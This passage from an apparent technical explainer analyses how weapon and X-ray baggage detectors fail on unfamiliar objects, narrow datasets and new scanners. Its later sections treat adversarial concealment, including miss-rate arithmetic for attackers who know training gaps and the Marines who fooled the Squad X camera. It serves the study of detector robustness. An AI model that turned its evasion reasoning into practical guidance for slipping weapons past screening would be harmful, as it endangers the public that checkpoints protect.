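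*FindMeIfYouCan* contains 7,767 images, which Montoya and colleagues checked by hand for known classes. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, the "near" images include zebras, foxes, laptops and beds, and the "far" images show objects less like the training classes. The "farther" images are for detectors trained on driving scenes, which have even less in common with the test images. Because the benchmark has labelled boxes for the unknown objects, it can separate those that receive a known label, those that the system flags as unknown, and those that it ignores. An object counts as ignored if no predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it, so a few ignored objects may have had a badly placed box.

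Every system in the benchmark combines a detector with an added score that can relabel a box as unknown. One of these scores flagged fewer than 2% of the objects when used with Faster R-CNN, so its results show roughly how the detector behaves alone:

| Test images | Known label | Flagged as unknown | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 43.0% | 1.8% | 55.2% |
| COCO, far | 20.2% | 0.4% | 79.4% |
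| COCO, farther | 4.3% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| OpenImages, near | 33.4% | 1.7% | 64.9% |
| OpenImages, far | 12.7% | 0.0% | 87.3% |
| OpenImages, farther | 3.7% | 0.5% | 95.8% |

In every group, detectors ignored objects more often than they misnamed them. As the objects became less familiar, detectors ignored them more often and misnamed them less often. This fits the two mechanisms, since a zebra has enough of a horse's features to get a high "horse" score, while an object unlike any training class gets only low scores. *OW-DAR* (Ye, Xi and Luo) describes the same division between visually similar and dissimilar unknown objects.

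The comparison between near and far objects is more reliable because the same detector produced both results. The farther results come from a detector trained on different images and classes, so they reflect more than the objects' distance. YOLOv8 behaved much like Faster R-CNN, but RT-DETR gave known labels to about 28% of the farther objects in COCO images and only 7% of the far ones. Its developers had pre-trained it on COCO, where many of the "unknown" objects have labels, which may explain the difference.

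A better added score changes the labels but can do little about ignored objects, because it only works on boxes the detector has already drawn. With the score that worked best for Faster R-CNN on the near COCO images, the share of unfamiliar objects given a known label fell from 43% to 14%, and the share flagged as unknown rose to 26%. The detector still ignored about 60%.

Even detectors trained to handle unknown objects misname some of them. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) reports that OW-DETR, a detector of this kind from 2022, gave known labels to 10,240 unknown objects in the first stage of a common benchmark. The newer method in that paper reduced the number to 3,648.

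All these figures come from photographs of everyday objects. The order of the results would probably be the same for weapons, because it follows from how detectors learn, but the percentages depend on the training classes, the test objects and the threshold.

### A test with metal brackets

Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) describe an early test with lookalikes in X-ray scans in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*. At Durham University, they assembled the Durham Adversarial Dataset (DAD), which has 200 scans of bags with real firearms or knives and 200 scans of bags with harmless L-shaped metal brackets, whose outline and material resemble those of a firearm in a scan. They counted any weapon detection as a true positive if the bag held a weapon and as a false positive if it held only a bracket.

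The detectors had learned from one of two other datasets. Dbf3 consists of bags that the Durham group packed and scanned itself, and SIXray10 is a part of the SIXray subway collection. The table shows two of the twelve combinations of detector and training data, first on test images from the training dataset and then on DAD:

| Detector and training data | True positives, own dataset | False positives, own dataset | True positives, DAD | False positives, DAD |
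|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Dbf3 | 99.87% | 0% | 81% | 11.5% |
| RetinaNet, SIXray10 | 83.17% | 0.18% | 40.5% | 5% |

The Faster R-CNN and the RetinaNet both used ResNet101, a 101-layer backbone. The Faster R-CNN missed 38 of the 200 weapons and marked a weapon in 23 of the 200 bags that contained brackets. The RetinaNet had the lowest false positive rate of all the combinations, but it missed 119 weapons. Some brackets were labelled as firearms, with scores of 0.80 and 0.85, and one was labelled as a knife, with a score of 0.91.

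The brackets and the weapons were in separate scans, so the brackets cannot explain why the Faster R-CNN found fewer real weapons, although Gaus and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to them. DAD came from a third make of scanner that neither training dataset had used, and its bags and weapons may also have differed. Detectors transferred fairly well between the other two scanners in the same paper, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that the new scanner caused the whole drop. The brackets probably caused many of the false positives, since a detector that relies on a metal L-shape should mistake them for weapons, but some could have come from ordinary items that looked unfamiliar on the new scanner. Scanning two hundred ordinary bags on the same machine would have shown how many false positives occur without brackets.

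### Why the threshold cures neither failure

Adjusting the confidence threshold changes how many boxes the detector keeps but not the order of their scores. A threshold can separate weapons from harmless objects perfectly only if every weapon scores higher than every harmless object.

In the softmax example, the drill's "handgun" score was 0.84 and the crossbow's was 0.07. A familiar handgun might score 0.95 in plain view, and another might score 0.60 when partly covered. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds both handguns, raises a false alarm on the drill and misses the crossbow. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the partly covered handgun as well as the crossbow. Lowering it to 0.05 flags the crossbow, along with the drill and any background region that scores above 0.05. No threshold flags the crossbow without also flagging the drill,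 because the drill scores higher.

Developers commonly choose the threshold that gives the best results on known classes. Montoya and colleagues used such a threshold for some of their detectors and suggest that a lower one could reveal more unknown objects, because the added scores could then be applied to more boxes. Lowering the threshold would help with unfamiliar objects that score just below it, but it would also cause more false alarms, which are an especially serious problem where weapons are rare. It also wouldn't correct wrong labels, such as "umbrella" assigned to a weapon with a score of 0.9.

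Changing the order of the scores requires changing the model or adding another source of information. Wu and colleagues argue that adjusting thresholds and added scores brings only incremental gains. They instead trained a YOLO detector further on synthetic images of unknown objects that resembled the known classes, teaching it to draw no box around them. This cut false detections on unknown objects by 91% in a test with driving data. The detector learned to ignore objects it used to misname, which helps if the object is a drill but creates a new miss if it is a crossbow that the detector used to mark as a handgun.

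## Dataset coverage and dataset size

More training images help a detector only if they add something the earlier ones lack. Coverage is how much of the variation found in real use also appears in the training data, and it can stay the same while a dataset grows. Ten thousand scans of one pistol might show it in every orientation and in many kinds of bag, but they would still include only one pistol design.

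Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on six X-ray datasets of 8,885 to 47,677 images and found no clear correlation between dataset size and performance. A YOLOv8 detector reached an mAP50 of 0.868 on OPIXray, the smallest dataset, and 0.845 on HiXray, which is five times larger. The datasets differ in classes and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Adding images to any one dataset might well have raised detectors' scores on it.

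### Many images of few things

Ten seconds of video of a man holding a pistol, recorded at 30 frames per second, contains 300 images. They all show the same man, pistol, room and lighting, and neighbouring frames may differ by only a few pixels.

Much of the training material for weapon detectors comes from video. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* used 665 frames of a man in an indoor room, 952 frames from 12 YouTube clips and 650 images from four recordings of a video game. The researchers doubled the dataset by adding a mirror image of every picture, which can turn a right-handed shooter into a left-handed one but adds no new guns, rooms or cameras. They then picked 3,000 images at random for training.

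Staged X-ray scans have a similar limit, because researchers own few weapons and pack them repeatedly. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced STCray, a set of 46,642 scans of bags that the researchers packed themselves. Its 3,329 labelled examples of 3D-printed guns cover only three designs, although the guns' position and surroundings vary a great deal.

Repetition in a test set also makes its results less certain. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth with the formula

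effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on images from the same source. If a detector finds a gun either in every frame of a clip or in none, ρ is 1. Take 300 test frames from 12 clips, or 25 per clip. With ρ = 0 they are worth 300 independent images, with ρ = 0.5 about 23, and with ρ = 1 only 12. A measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 300 independent images, but about 16 points with 23.

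### Near-copies in the test set

Repetition does more harm when researchers split the images into training and test sets at random. If they put 80% of a clip's frames in the training set, the chance that a test frame from the middle of the clip has at least one of its two adjacent frames in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The detector has then trained on a near-copy of almost every test image and can do well by memorising the scene, a problem known as data leakage.

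The same can happen with scans. If researchers scan one knife in forty bags and divide the scans at random into training and test sets, the test mostly measures whether the detector recognises that knife. They can avoid this by keeping all frames of a clip, or all scans of a physical object, in the same set. Velayudhan and colleagues, for example, used claw and brick hammers for training and other hammer designs for testing. Scans of real passengers' bags all come from the same scanner, but they have less of this problem because passengers bring different things.

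The handgun study with the YouTube clips allows a comparison between a test with probable leakage and one without. One test set had 300 images from the same 12 YouTube clips that supplied part of the training data. No test image was a training image, but the researchers had made the mirror images before the random selection, so the mirror image of a test picture could have been in the training set. The other test set had 300 images from a separate collection of people holding handguns in surveillance settings. The researchers also made a darkened version of the YouTube images and a separate half-size version to imitate a distant camera.

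The table gives AP and recall, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, for an ordinary YOLOv3 detector and for the study's own method, which also uses the holder's posture:

| Test images | YOLOv3, AP | YOLOv3, recall | With posture, AP | With posture, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clips as training | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same clips, darkened | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Same clips, shrunk | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
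| Separate collection | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The researchers attribute the low scores on the separate collection to differences in lighting, camera perspective and image distortion. But darkening and shrinking the familiar scenes lowered scores much less, and the posture method even scored higher on the shrunken images than on the originals. Artificial darkening only roughly imitates poor lighting, but the results suggest that new people, guns, rooms and camera angles also mattered. Leakage may also have raised the scores on the YouTube images, and the study can't separate that effect from the greater difficulty of the new images.

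Almost all the loss came from missed handguns. YOLOv3's precision was 0.79 on the YouTube images and 0.86 on the separate collection, while its recall fell by more than two thirds. An operator would not have noticed the problem, because the alerts were mostly correct. However, nearly all the test images contained a handgun, so there were few chances for false alarms. The *CCTV-Gun* benchmark showed an even larger gap between performance on held-back crime footage and performance on crime footage when detectors had been trained only on acted scenes.

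### Claims of generalisation from one collection

Despite such results, researchers still infer from a held-back part of their own data that a detector will work elsewhere, as Dumitru and Spînu did for their weapon detector. They gave their surveillance system's action recogniser a harder test. It labels short clips as normal behaviour, a fight or vandalism, and its accuracy fell from 94.3% on held-back clips to 86.7% on 150 clips from UCF-Crime, a separate collection of real surveillance video. Recall fell from 94% to 82% for fights and from 95% to 78% for vandalism. They judged whole clips in one test and short excerpts in the other, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they report no similar test of the weapon detector, though it would have been far more informative than the detector's second score on familiar collections.

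In *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026) trained a YOLOv8 detector to find rods and sticks, which they describe as common weapons in India but rare in public datasets. They recorded 15 scenes with one smartphone, chose 336 frames by hand to avoid duplicates, and added 7,623 public images of guns and knives. The detector's AP for blunt objects on the validation images was 0.658 after 50 passes through the training data and 0.754 after 100. They concluded that the detector was not overfitting and was suitable for campuses, public spaces and transport.

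The rise in AP is weak evidence for that conclusion. Mandal and colleagues do not describe how they divided the frames from their 15 scenes, about 22 from each, between training and validation. If they assigned 80% of the frames to training at random, a given scene had less than a 1% chance (0.8²²) of contributing nothing to the validation set. Longer training could then have raised the score by fitting these scenes more closely, even if it did not improve detection of rods filmed elsewhere. They also used the validation images to choose between 50 and 100 passes, which left no unused images for a final test. Testing on a sixteenth scene, recorded with different rods and another camera, would have been a small but much better check.

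### Measuring combinatorial coverage

Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, counts combinations of conditions rather than images. Testers list the factors that might affect a program, such as the operating system and the browser, and check which combinations of their values they have tried. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the US standards agency NIST, adapted the measure to compare machine-learning datasets.

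Each factor takes one of several values in every image. A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the factors, so "revolver, seen from above" is a two-way combination, or pair. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset as

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations in the dataset) / (all valid t-way combinations)

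A second measure compares training data with test data or with data from use:

t-way difference = (t-way combinations in the test data but not in the training data) / (t-way combinations in the test data)

A difference of 0 means that every combination in the test data also occurs in training, and 1 means that none does.

Suppose an airport wants to cover 6 handgun designs, 8 orientations, 5 bag types, 4 levels of clutter and 3 scanners. There are 6 × 8 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 full combinations. The number of pairs is the sum over every two factors:

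6×8 + 6×5 + 6×4 + 6×3 + 8×5 + 8×4 + 8×3 + 5×4 + 5×3 + 4×3 = 263

Each scan contains ten of these pairs, because there are ten ways to choose two of the five factors. Covering all 263 pairs takes at least 48 scans, since designs and orientations alone form 48 pairs, and 48 well-chosen scans are enough. A collection of 10,000 scans could cover far fewer pairs. If it used only 2 of the designs, 2 bag types and 1 scanner, but every orientation and clutter level, it would contain at most 100 of the 263 pairs (38% coverage). If all 263 pairs occurred in use, the difference measure would be 163/263, or 0.62.

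Covering all pairs guarantees that each value of a factor appears in training at least once with each value of every other factor. For instance, every design appears on every scanner, which makes it harder for the detector to rely on a scanner's colours to identify a design.

Covering every pair does not guarantee that larger combinations appear. The example has 1,294 three-way combinations, and each scan contains ten, so 48 scans can cover at most 480, or 37%. A detector might find a certain gun in clutter, find it from an unusual angle, and find other guns from that angle in clutter, but still miss that gun from that angle in clutter. One image of a pair may also be too little to learn from, so 48 scans are unlikely to train a good detector. In software testing, a program that has handled a combination correctly will usually do so again, but a detector can miss a gun in circumstances that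 its training images included.

Coverage can also be high despite a serious gap. Suppose the airport's collection contains every pair except those involving the third scanner. It is missing 6 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 23 pairs, so coverage is still 240/263, or 91%, even though the detector was trained on no images from that scanner. The calculation gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how important it is or how often it occurs in use.

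Measured coverage depends on which factors are listed. If the list omits what lies on top of the gun, a dataset can reach full coverage without any images of a gun under a laptop. Harmless objects also need coverage, as the false alarms on metal brackets showed. Researchers often lack the records needed to calculate coverage. The public X-ray datasets that Cani and colleagues surveyed generally give each item's class and a box or outline, but not its design or orientation.

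Some evidence suggests that the measure is useful. According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Lanus and colleagues found that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. In a later pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined both whether each combination occurs and how often. An uneven distribution sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the performance of several classical machine-learning methods, and adding data did not always remove the effect. Neither study tested weapon detectors, so how well pair coverage predicts a detector's recall is still unknown.

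### Guns and handcuffs in PIDray

Counting the training examples of each class is a common but limited way to check coverage, because a detector can perform very differently on classes with similar counts. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues (2023) trained six detectors on three X-ray datasets. One dataset, PIDray, has twelve classes of prohibited items from airports and from subway and railway stations. Its training set contains 2,178 guns and 2,096 handcuffs. In the easy test, where each image has one prohibited item, the Cascade R-CNN detector had an average precision (AP) of 0.989 for handcuffs and 0.158 for guns.

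The table gives its results for seven of the classes. The third column compares the typical size of the items in the two sets, measured by the median area of their labelled boxes:

| Class | Training examples | Training area / easy-test area | AP, easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton | 1,513 | 1.05 | 0.985 |
| Handcuffs | 2,096 | 0.91 | 0.989 |
| Gun | 2,178 | 0.43 | 0.158 |
| Sprayer | 2,970 | 0.56 | 0.775 |
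| Knife | 3,290 | 1.21 | 0.379 |
| Hammer | 3,546 | 0.68 | 0.960 |
| Power bank | 5,171 | 0.87 | 0.953 |

Batons had the fewest training examples of any class but one of the highest APs. Across all twelve classes, the rank correlation between the number of training examples and AP was only about 0.08. All six detectors did badly on the easy guns, with APs from 0.088 to 0.506. The best of them, a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone, was trained on the same images as the others, so the training data alone did not determine AP.

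Isaac-Medina and colleagues do not explain the low gun scores on PIDray. Cani and colleagues also found guns among PIDray's hardest classes, and they associate low scores with complex shapes. But shape alone can't be the reason, because they found guns among the easiest classes in SIXray, and the six detectors that Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested had APs of 0.88 to 0.91 on SIXray firearms.

Object size is a better candidate explanation. The typical gun in the easy test covers more than twice the area of the typical training gun. X-ray scans don't have the perspective that makes nearby objects look larger in photographs, so a difference this big suggests different guns, orientations or image scale. In PIDray's test of deliberately hidden items, the guns are about as large as in training, and Cascade R-CNN's AP for guns rose to 0.655 although its mAP over all classes fell. But size doesn't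 explain every result. In a third test, with several prohibited items per image, the guns are as large as those in the easy test, yet AP for guns was 0.416. Knives scored poorly without a comparable difference in size, and hammers scored well despite a moderate one.

Another possible explanation is that the detectors boxed only part of some guns. Their false "gun" boxes in the easy test had a median area only 33% to 38% of that of the labelled guns, which is close to the size of the training guns. A box that lies inside the labelled one and covers 35% of it has an IoU of 0.35, so the scoring would count it as a false alarm and the gun as a miss, even though a guard would have opened the right bag. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest partial boxes as one reason for missed guns in the hidden test. Scoring the easy test again at a lower IoU requirement would show how many of its misses were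 of this kind. Until someone does this or compares the guns in the two sets, the cause is not established.

### Two cross-scanner results

A dataset may also leave out some scanners, and published tests of detectors on unfamiliar scanners have produced widely different results. Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on Dbf3, from a Smiths Detection machine, and tested them on SIXray10, from a Nuctech machine, then swapped the two datasets. Velayudhan and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on STCray, made with a single ANER scanner, and tested it on SIXray and PIDray together.

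| | Gaus and colleagues | Velayudhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dbf3 or SIXray10 | STCray |
| Test data | The other of the two | SIXray and PIDray |
| Classes | Firearms and knives | Classes shared by the datasets, including tools |
| Result on other scanners | mAP of 0.76 to 0.91 | Accuracy of 1.5% at an IoU of 0.5 |
| Result on own dataset | mAP of 0.83 to 0.88 | None reported for Faster R-CNN |

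Gaus and colleagues found that changing the scanner had little effect on three detectors trained on Dbf3. These detectors scored 0.81 to 0.85 on SIXray10, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the same detectors trained on SIXray10. When the detectors were trained on SIXray10 and tested on Dbf3, RetinaNet's AP for knives fell to 0.66, which the researchers attribute to differences in the knives' shapes. Faster R-CNN reached 0.91, slightly better than its score when trained on Dbf3.

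The difference in metrics could explain part of the contrast with Velayudhan and colleagues. Accuracy, unlike mAP, depends on which boxes the researchers keep. If an unfamiliar scanner lowers every confidence score, a detector may lose most of its boxes at a fixed threshold but still rank weapons above clutter, which would give it a reasonable mAP. Badly placed boxes explain little of the low accuracy, which was still only 4.9% when a box needed an IoU of just 0.25 to count as a match.

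Another experiment by Velayudhan and colleagues suggests that the metric probably doesn't explain most of the gap. They trained image classifiers on STCray to name the prohibited items in a scan without locating them, then tested the classifiers on SIXray and PIDray. The eight classifiers other than their own model had mAPs between 0.04 and 0.11. Random guessing would score roughly 0.1 if there were ten equally common classes and each scan contained one item. These eight classifiers therefore transferred very badly, even though they were scored by mAP and didn't have to locate the items.

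The choice of classes probably contributed. Firearms and knives are mostly dense metal objects that stand out in a scan, and a detector with only those two classes has few ways to misname an item. Velayudhan and colleagues used at least five classes, including wrenches and pliers, which even their own model sometimes confused. But detectors trained and tested on PIDray reach mAPs of about 0.8 to 0.9 in the easy test with twelve classes, so having more classes can't by itself bring a score close to zero.

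The datasets also differ in how they were collected. Researchers packed the bags in Dbf3 and STCray, while SIXray contains real passengers' bags. Since detectors trained on Dbf3 did well on SIXray10, staging alone doesn't prevent transfer. Researchers deliberately hid many of the items in STCray, so detectors trained on it may have learned to rely on features that are less useful in ordinary luggage, but nobody has tested this. Velayudhan and colleagues also pooled their results for SIXray and PIDray, so readers can't tell whether their Faster R-CNN failed equally on both.

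The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a score for the Faster R-CNN on STCray's own test images. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the 1.5% reflects a failure to transfer, poor training or an error in the set-up. Velayudhan and colleagues included the detector as a comparison for their own model, STING-BEE, which reached 8.7%, and did not investigate why the detector did so badly. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about scanners in general, and the results of Gaus and colleagues cover only two machines and two classes. The same detectors missed many more weapons on the Durham group's third make of scanner, but the bags and weapons may have changed too.

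Results on the EDS dataset fall between these extremes. Its makers packed bags with ten classes of everyday objects and scanned them on three machines. Cani and colleagues trained each of their ten detectors on one machine's scans and tested it on another's, for all six pairings. The mAP50 ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 for YOLOv8 and from 0.56 to 0.70 for Co-DETR, a transformer-based detector and the best of the ten. They do not report scores for training and testing on the same machine, so it is again unknown what share of the errors the change of scanner caused.

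All ten detectors had their two lowest scores when trained on images from scanner 1 and tested on images from scanner 2, or the reverse. These two scanners also differ most in how large objects appear in their images. About 73% of the objects from scanner 1 cover more than 96 by 96 pixels, compared with 29% from scanner 2 and 54% from scanner 3. Detectors may therefore struggle with a new scanner partly because familiar objects appear at an unfamiliar size, as may have happened with PIDray's guns. If so, resizing the images before training could recover some of the lost performance without new scans.

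To find out how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the scanners, researchers could train the same Faster R-CNN separately on Dbf3, SIXray and STCray, then test each trained model on all three datasets. Every test would use only the firearm and knife classes and measure mAP. The nine scores would include the missing baseline and show whether STCray is unusually hard to learn from or SIXray and Dbf3 are unusually alike.

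## How deliberate concealment differs from chance

A traveller who forgets a pocket knife at the bottom of a bag may pack a laptop on top of it, and a detector trained on few such scans may miss the knife. Someone who wants to get a knife through can choose a rare arrangement like this every time, although the two scans might look identical. Hiding or disguising an object to make a detector miss it is called adversarial concealment.

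A good score on ordinary bags is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works against people who try to evade it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, similarly does not treat tests against random corruption as evidence of safety against an adversary who adapts.

### What counts as an adversarial input

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. The input need not look odd or resemble an earlier image. By this definition, a handgun under a laptop is adversarial only if someone put it there deliberately.

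Much of the research uses a narrower definition. It grew out of the discovery that changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers take an image x that the model f labels correctly as y, and look for a small change δ to its pixels such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that followed these rules, often citing security as the motive. But they could not find a real product or system whose attackers would have to make their changes unnoticeable. The narrow definition remains common. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025) still describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample, although *From Approximation to Emergence* treats both the size limit and the way of measuring size as modelling assumptions.

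The narrow definition fits weapon detection poorly because there is no original image to alter before a bag is packed. Spam is similar. Gilmer and colleagues show an advertising image that a spammer made from scratch to get past a filter.

### What an attacker is free to change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| Type of input | Limits on the attacker | Example |
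|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Must start from a given input and change it unnoticeably | None found in a real system |
| Content-preserving change | Must start from a given input and keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | May use any input that looks genuine to people | A disguised face at an entrance with guards |
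| Content-constrained input | May use any input that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | May use anything | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

The content-constrained type includes inputs that only have to keep their function. Malware, for example, can take any form as long as it still runs. A concealed weapon is also this type, since it must work but need not look like a weapon. If a guard is watching, the weapon must also avoid looking suspicious.

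A disguised weapon must still work, and this constraint helps detection by X-ray more than by camera, because a scan may still show the weapon's working parts under a changed exterior.

Attackers also differ in the error they need. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, such as the name of an employee who may enter a building. A person hiding a weapon has an easier task, because the detector can either miss the weapon or give it any harmless label.

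### Average and worst-case misses

Suppose there are 20 ways of concealing a certain item. The training data contain 19 of them, and the detector misses the item 5% of the time when someone uses one of these. The data contain no examples of the twentieth, and the detector misses 80% of the items concealed that way. If a share s of the concealed items use the absent way, then

average miss rate = (1 − s) × 5% + s × 80%

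The average depends on who or what does the choosing:

| How the way is chosen | Share using the absent way | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, in ordinary traffic | 1% | 5.75% |
| By a person picking blindly | 5% | 8.75% |
| By a person who knows the gap | 100% | 80% |

The worst-case miss rate is the highest miss rate for any single method of concealment, which is 80% here. A person who chooses a method without knowing which ones the detector misses does only slightly better than chance, because the detector has learned to find what 19 in 20 such choices produce.

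Developers who rely on an average over ordinary traffic can also choose the wrong improvement. Cutting misses on the 19 covered ways from 5% to 4% lowers the average to 4.76%, while cutting misses on the twentieth way from 80% to 5% lowers it only to 5%. A team that judges its work by the average would choose the first improvement and leave the worst case at 80%. It might not notice the problem, since a test set of 100 concealed items from ordinary traffic has a 37% chance of containing no example of the twentieth way.

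### Knowledge, tries and cost

A person with partial knowledge, who has narrowed the ways of hiding an item to four, including the one absent from the training data, would get the item through 23.75% of the time by picking among them at random. Security researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, and "black-box" if the attacker knows little or nothing. In the example, the attacker only needs to know what the training data contain, and using that knowledge takes no technical skill.

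Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from case studies that people who defeat machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they also noted a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker had evaded a network intrusion detector by calculating how its output depends on each input. Computer networks differ greatly from baggage checks, but attackers have the same incentive to use the easiest method that works.

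The number of tries matters because no detector is perfect even on familiar objects. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an ordinary error. With a 5% miss rate, someone who could try repeatedly without penalty would succeed about once in 20 tries, even if the training data had no gaps. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was then the best defended against attacks limited to small changes. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle often caused an error, and the median number of tries needed to find one was six.

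Each attempt at a checkpoint risks a search and an arrest. A person who picks a method blindly in the 20-way example has a 91% chance of being caught the first time. However, if 20 people each try once, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets through. A successful attempt has a 46% chance (0.04/0.0875) of having used the method absent from the training data, so anyone who repeats that attempt's method has about a 39% chance of getting through, up from 8.75% for a blind pick. Limiting what people can learn from successes and failures is therefore a defence in itself.

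A person hiding an object may not choose the method that the detector misses most often, because it may take more time or skill than the others, or may look odd to a guard. A detector that people can fool may still be useful if fooling it is difficult. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about malware classifiers that rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put costs into a simple model for deciding whether to use a "robust" model, one built to resist attacks, which is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. The largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is then

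z = c_a p A / (c_n (1 − p) + c_a p)

where A is the normal model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and c_a and c_n are the costs of an error on an attack and on an ordinary input. If the two costs are equal, A is 95% and p is 1%, z is 0.95 percentage points. On this basis, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, though they accept that an error on an attack can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one.

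In weapon screening, z rises as missed attacks become more harmful and falls as attacks become rarer. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, z rises to about 48 points. If, in addition, only one input in 100,000 is an attack, z falls to about 0.1. The answer depends on these two numbers, which a checkpoint operator can only guess, and on the pessimistic assumption that attacks on the normal model never fail.

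The detector is also rarely the only obstacle. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) criticise research that treats fooling a model as equivalent to defeating the system around it. Suppose a guard also looks at every bag, and the twentieth way of concealing the item looks odd to people. The guard might catch 90% of the items the detector misses when they are concealed that way, but only 20% of the other missed items. The system as a whole would then miss 8% of items concealed the twentieth way and 4% of the rest, so the sixteenfold difference in the detector's miss rates would shrink to a twofold one.

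### Who moves first

The side that moves second can adapt to the first. Defenders can collect examples of a concealment method and train on them if attackers keep using it. But when a detector stays unchanged after installation, attackers can study its results before choosing their method. Research on defences has often underestimated this second situation. Gilmer and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported, in several cases because the new attack took the defence into account.

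Spam filtering is a repeated game. Spammers find a wording that gets through, recipients mark the messages as spam, and developers retrain the filter. Then the spammers try something else. The filter never becomes perfect, but each successful trick soon stops working because it produces thousands of labelled examples.

Weapon detection is also a repeated game, but a slower one that gives the defender less information. When a weapon passes a checkpoint unnoticed, there is usually no record of the miss, so the person who carried it learns that the gap exists but the operator may not. Developers can partly compensate by repeatedly collecting data from colleagues who try to beat the current detector. In the 20-way example, adding the absent way to the training data might bring its miss rate down to 5%, but someone could then devise a twenty-first way that the data don't cover.

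### Disguise, hiding and computed patterns

Disguise changes how the object itself looks, and the object may then be in plain view. Training on examples of disguised weapons can help only if the weapons still differ visibly from the harmless objects they imitate.

Hiding an object behind or among other things changes how much of it the sensor records, but not the object itself. Tests on X-ray benchmarks have measured how much this lowers detection scores. Training on more varied clutter can teach a detector to use the remaining evidence, and a second viewing angle can provide more evidence.

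An attacker with technical knowledge can also compute a visual pattern that exploits how a particular model processes images. Such a pattern can cause errors even on objects that the training data cover well.

### The Squad X test

A much-repeated story about deliberate concealment comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre. It concerns Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to make small infantry units more aware of their surroundings. One of its prototypes was meant to detect approaching people. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, an article on the military news site Task & Purpose, retells the story in some detail.

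For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to give it data. On the seventh day, eight Marines played a game in which they tried to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected. The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The published retellings do not describe how the other three avoided detection.

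According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect only people walking. This explanation fits the somersaulting pair well, because they were in full view in a posture that the training data lacked. It fits the pair under the box less well. If the box covered them completely, the camera recorded no part of a person, and training on more human postures would not have helped. A human sentry would have become suspicious because boxes don't normally move by themselves, which is knowledge about boxes rather than about what people look like. The man with the tree may have been partly hidden, partly disguised or both.

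The Marines knew exactly what the software's training data contained because they had spent six days producing the data, and they did not need to know how the software worked. They were in nearly the same position as the person in the 20-way example who knows the gap, and were much better placed to evade the detector than a stranger encountering it for the first time.

The story omits the most important comparison, which is how often the system detected a Marine who simply walked up to it on the seventh day. If the lighting had changed or someone had set the confidence threshold too high, the system might have missed everyone, whether or not they somersaulted. The sample is also small. Two pairs moved together, so the eight Marines made at most six separate attempts. A system that normally detects 30% of such approaches would miss all six about 12% of the time.

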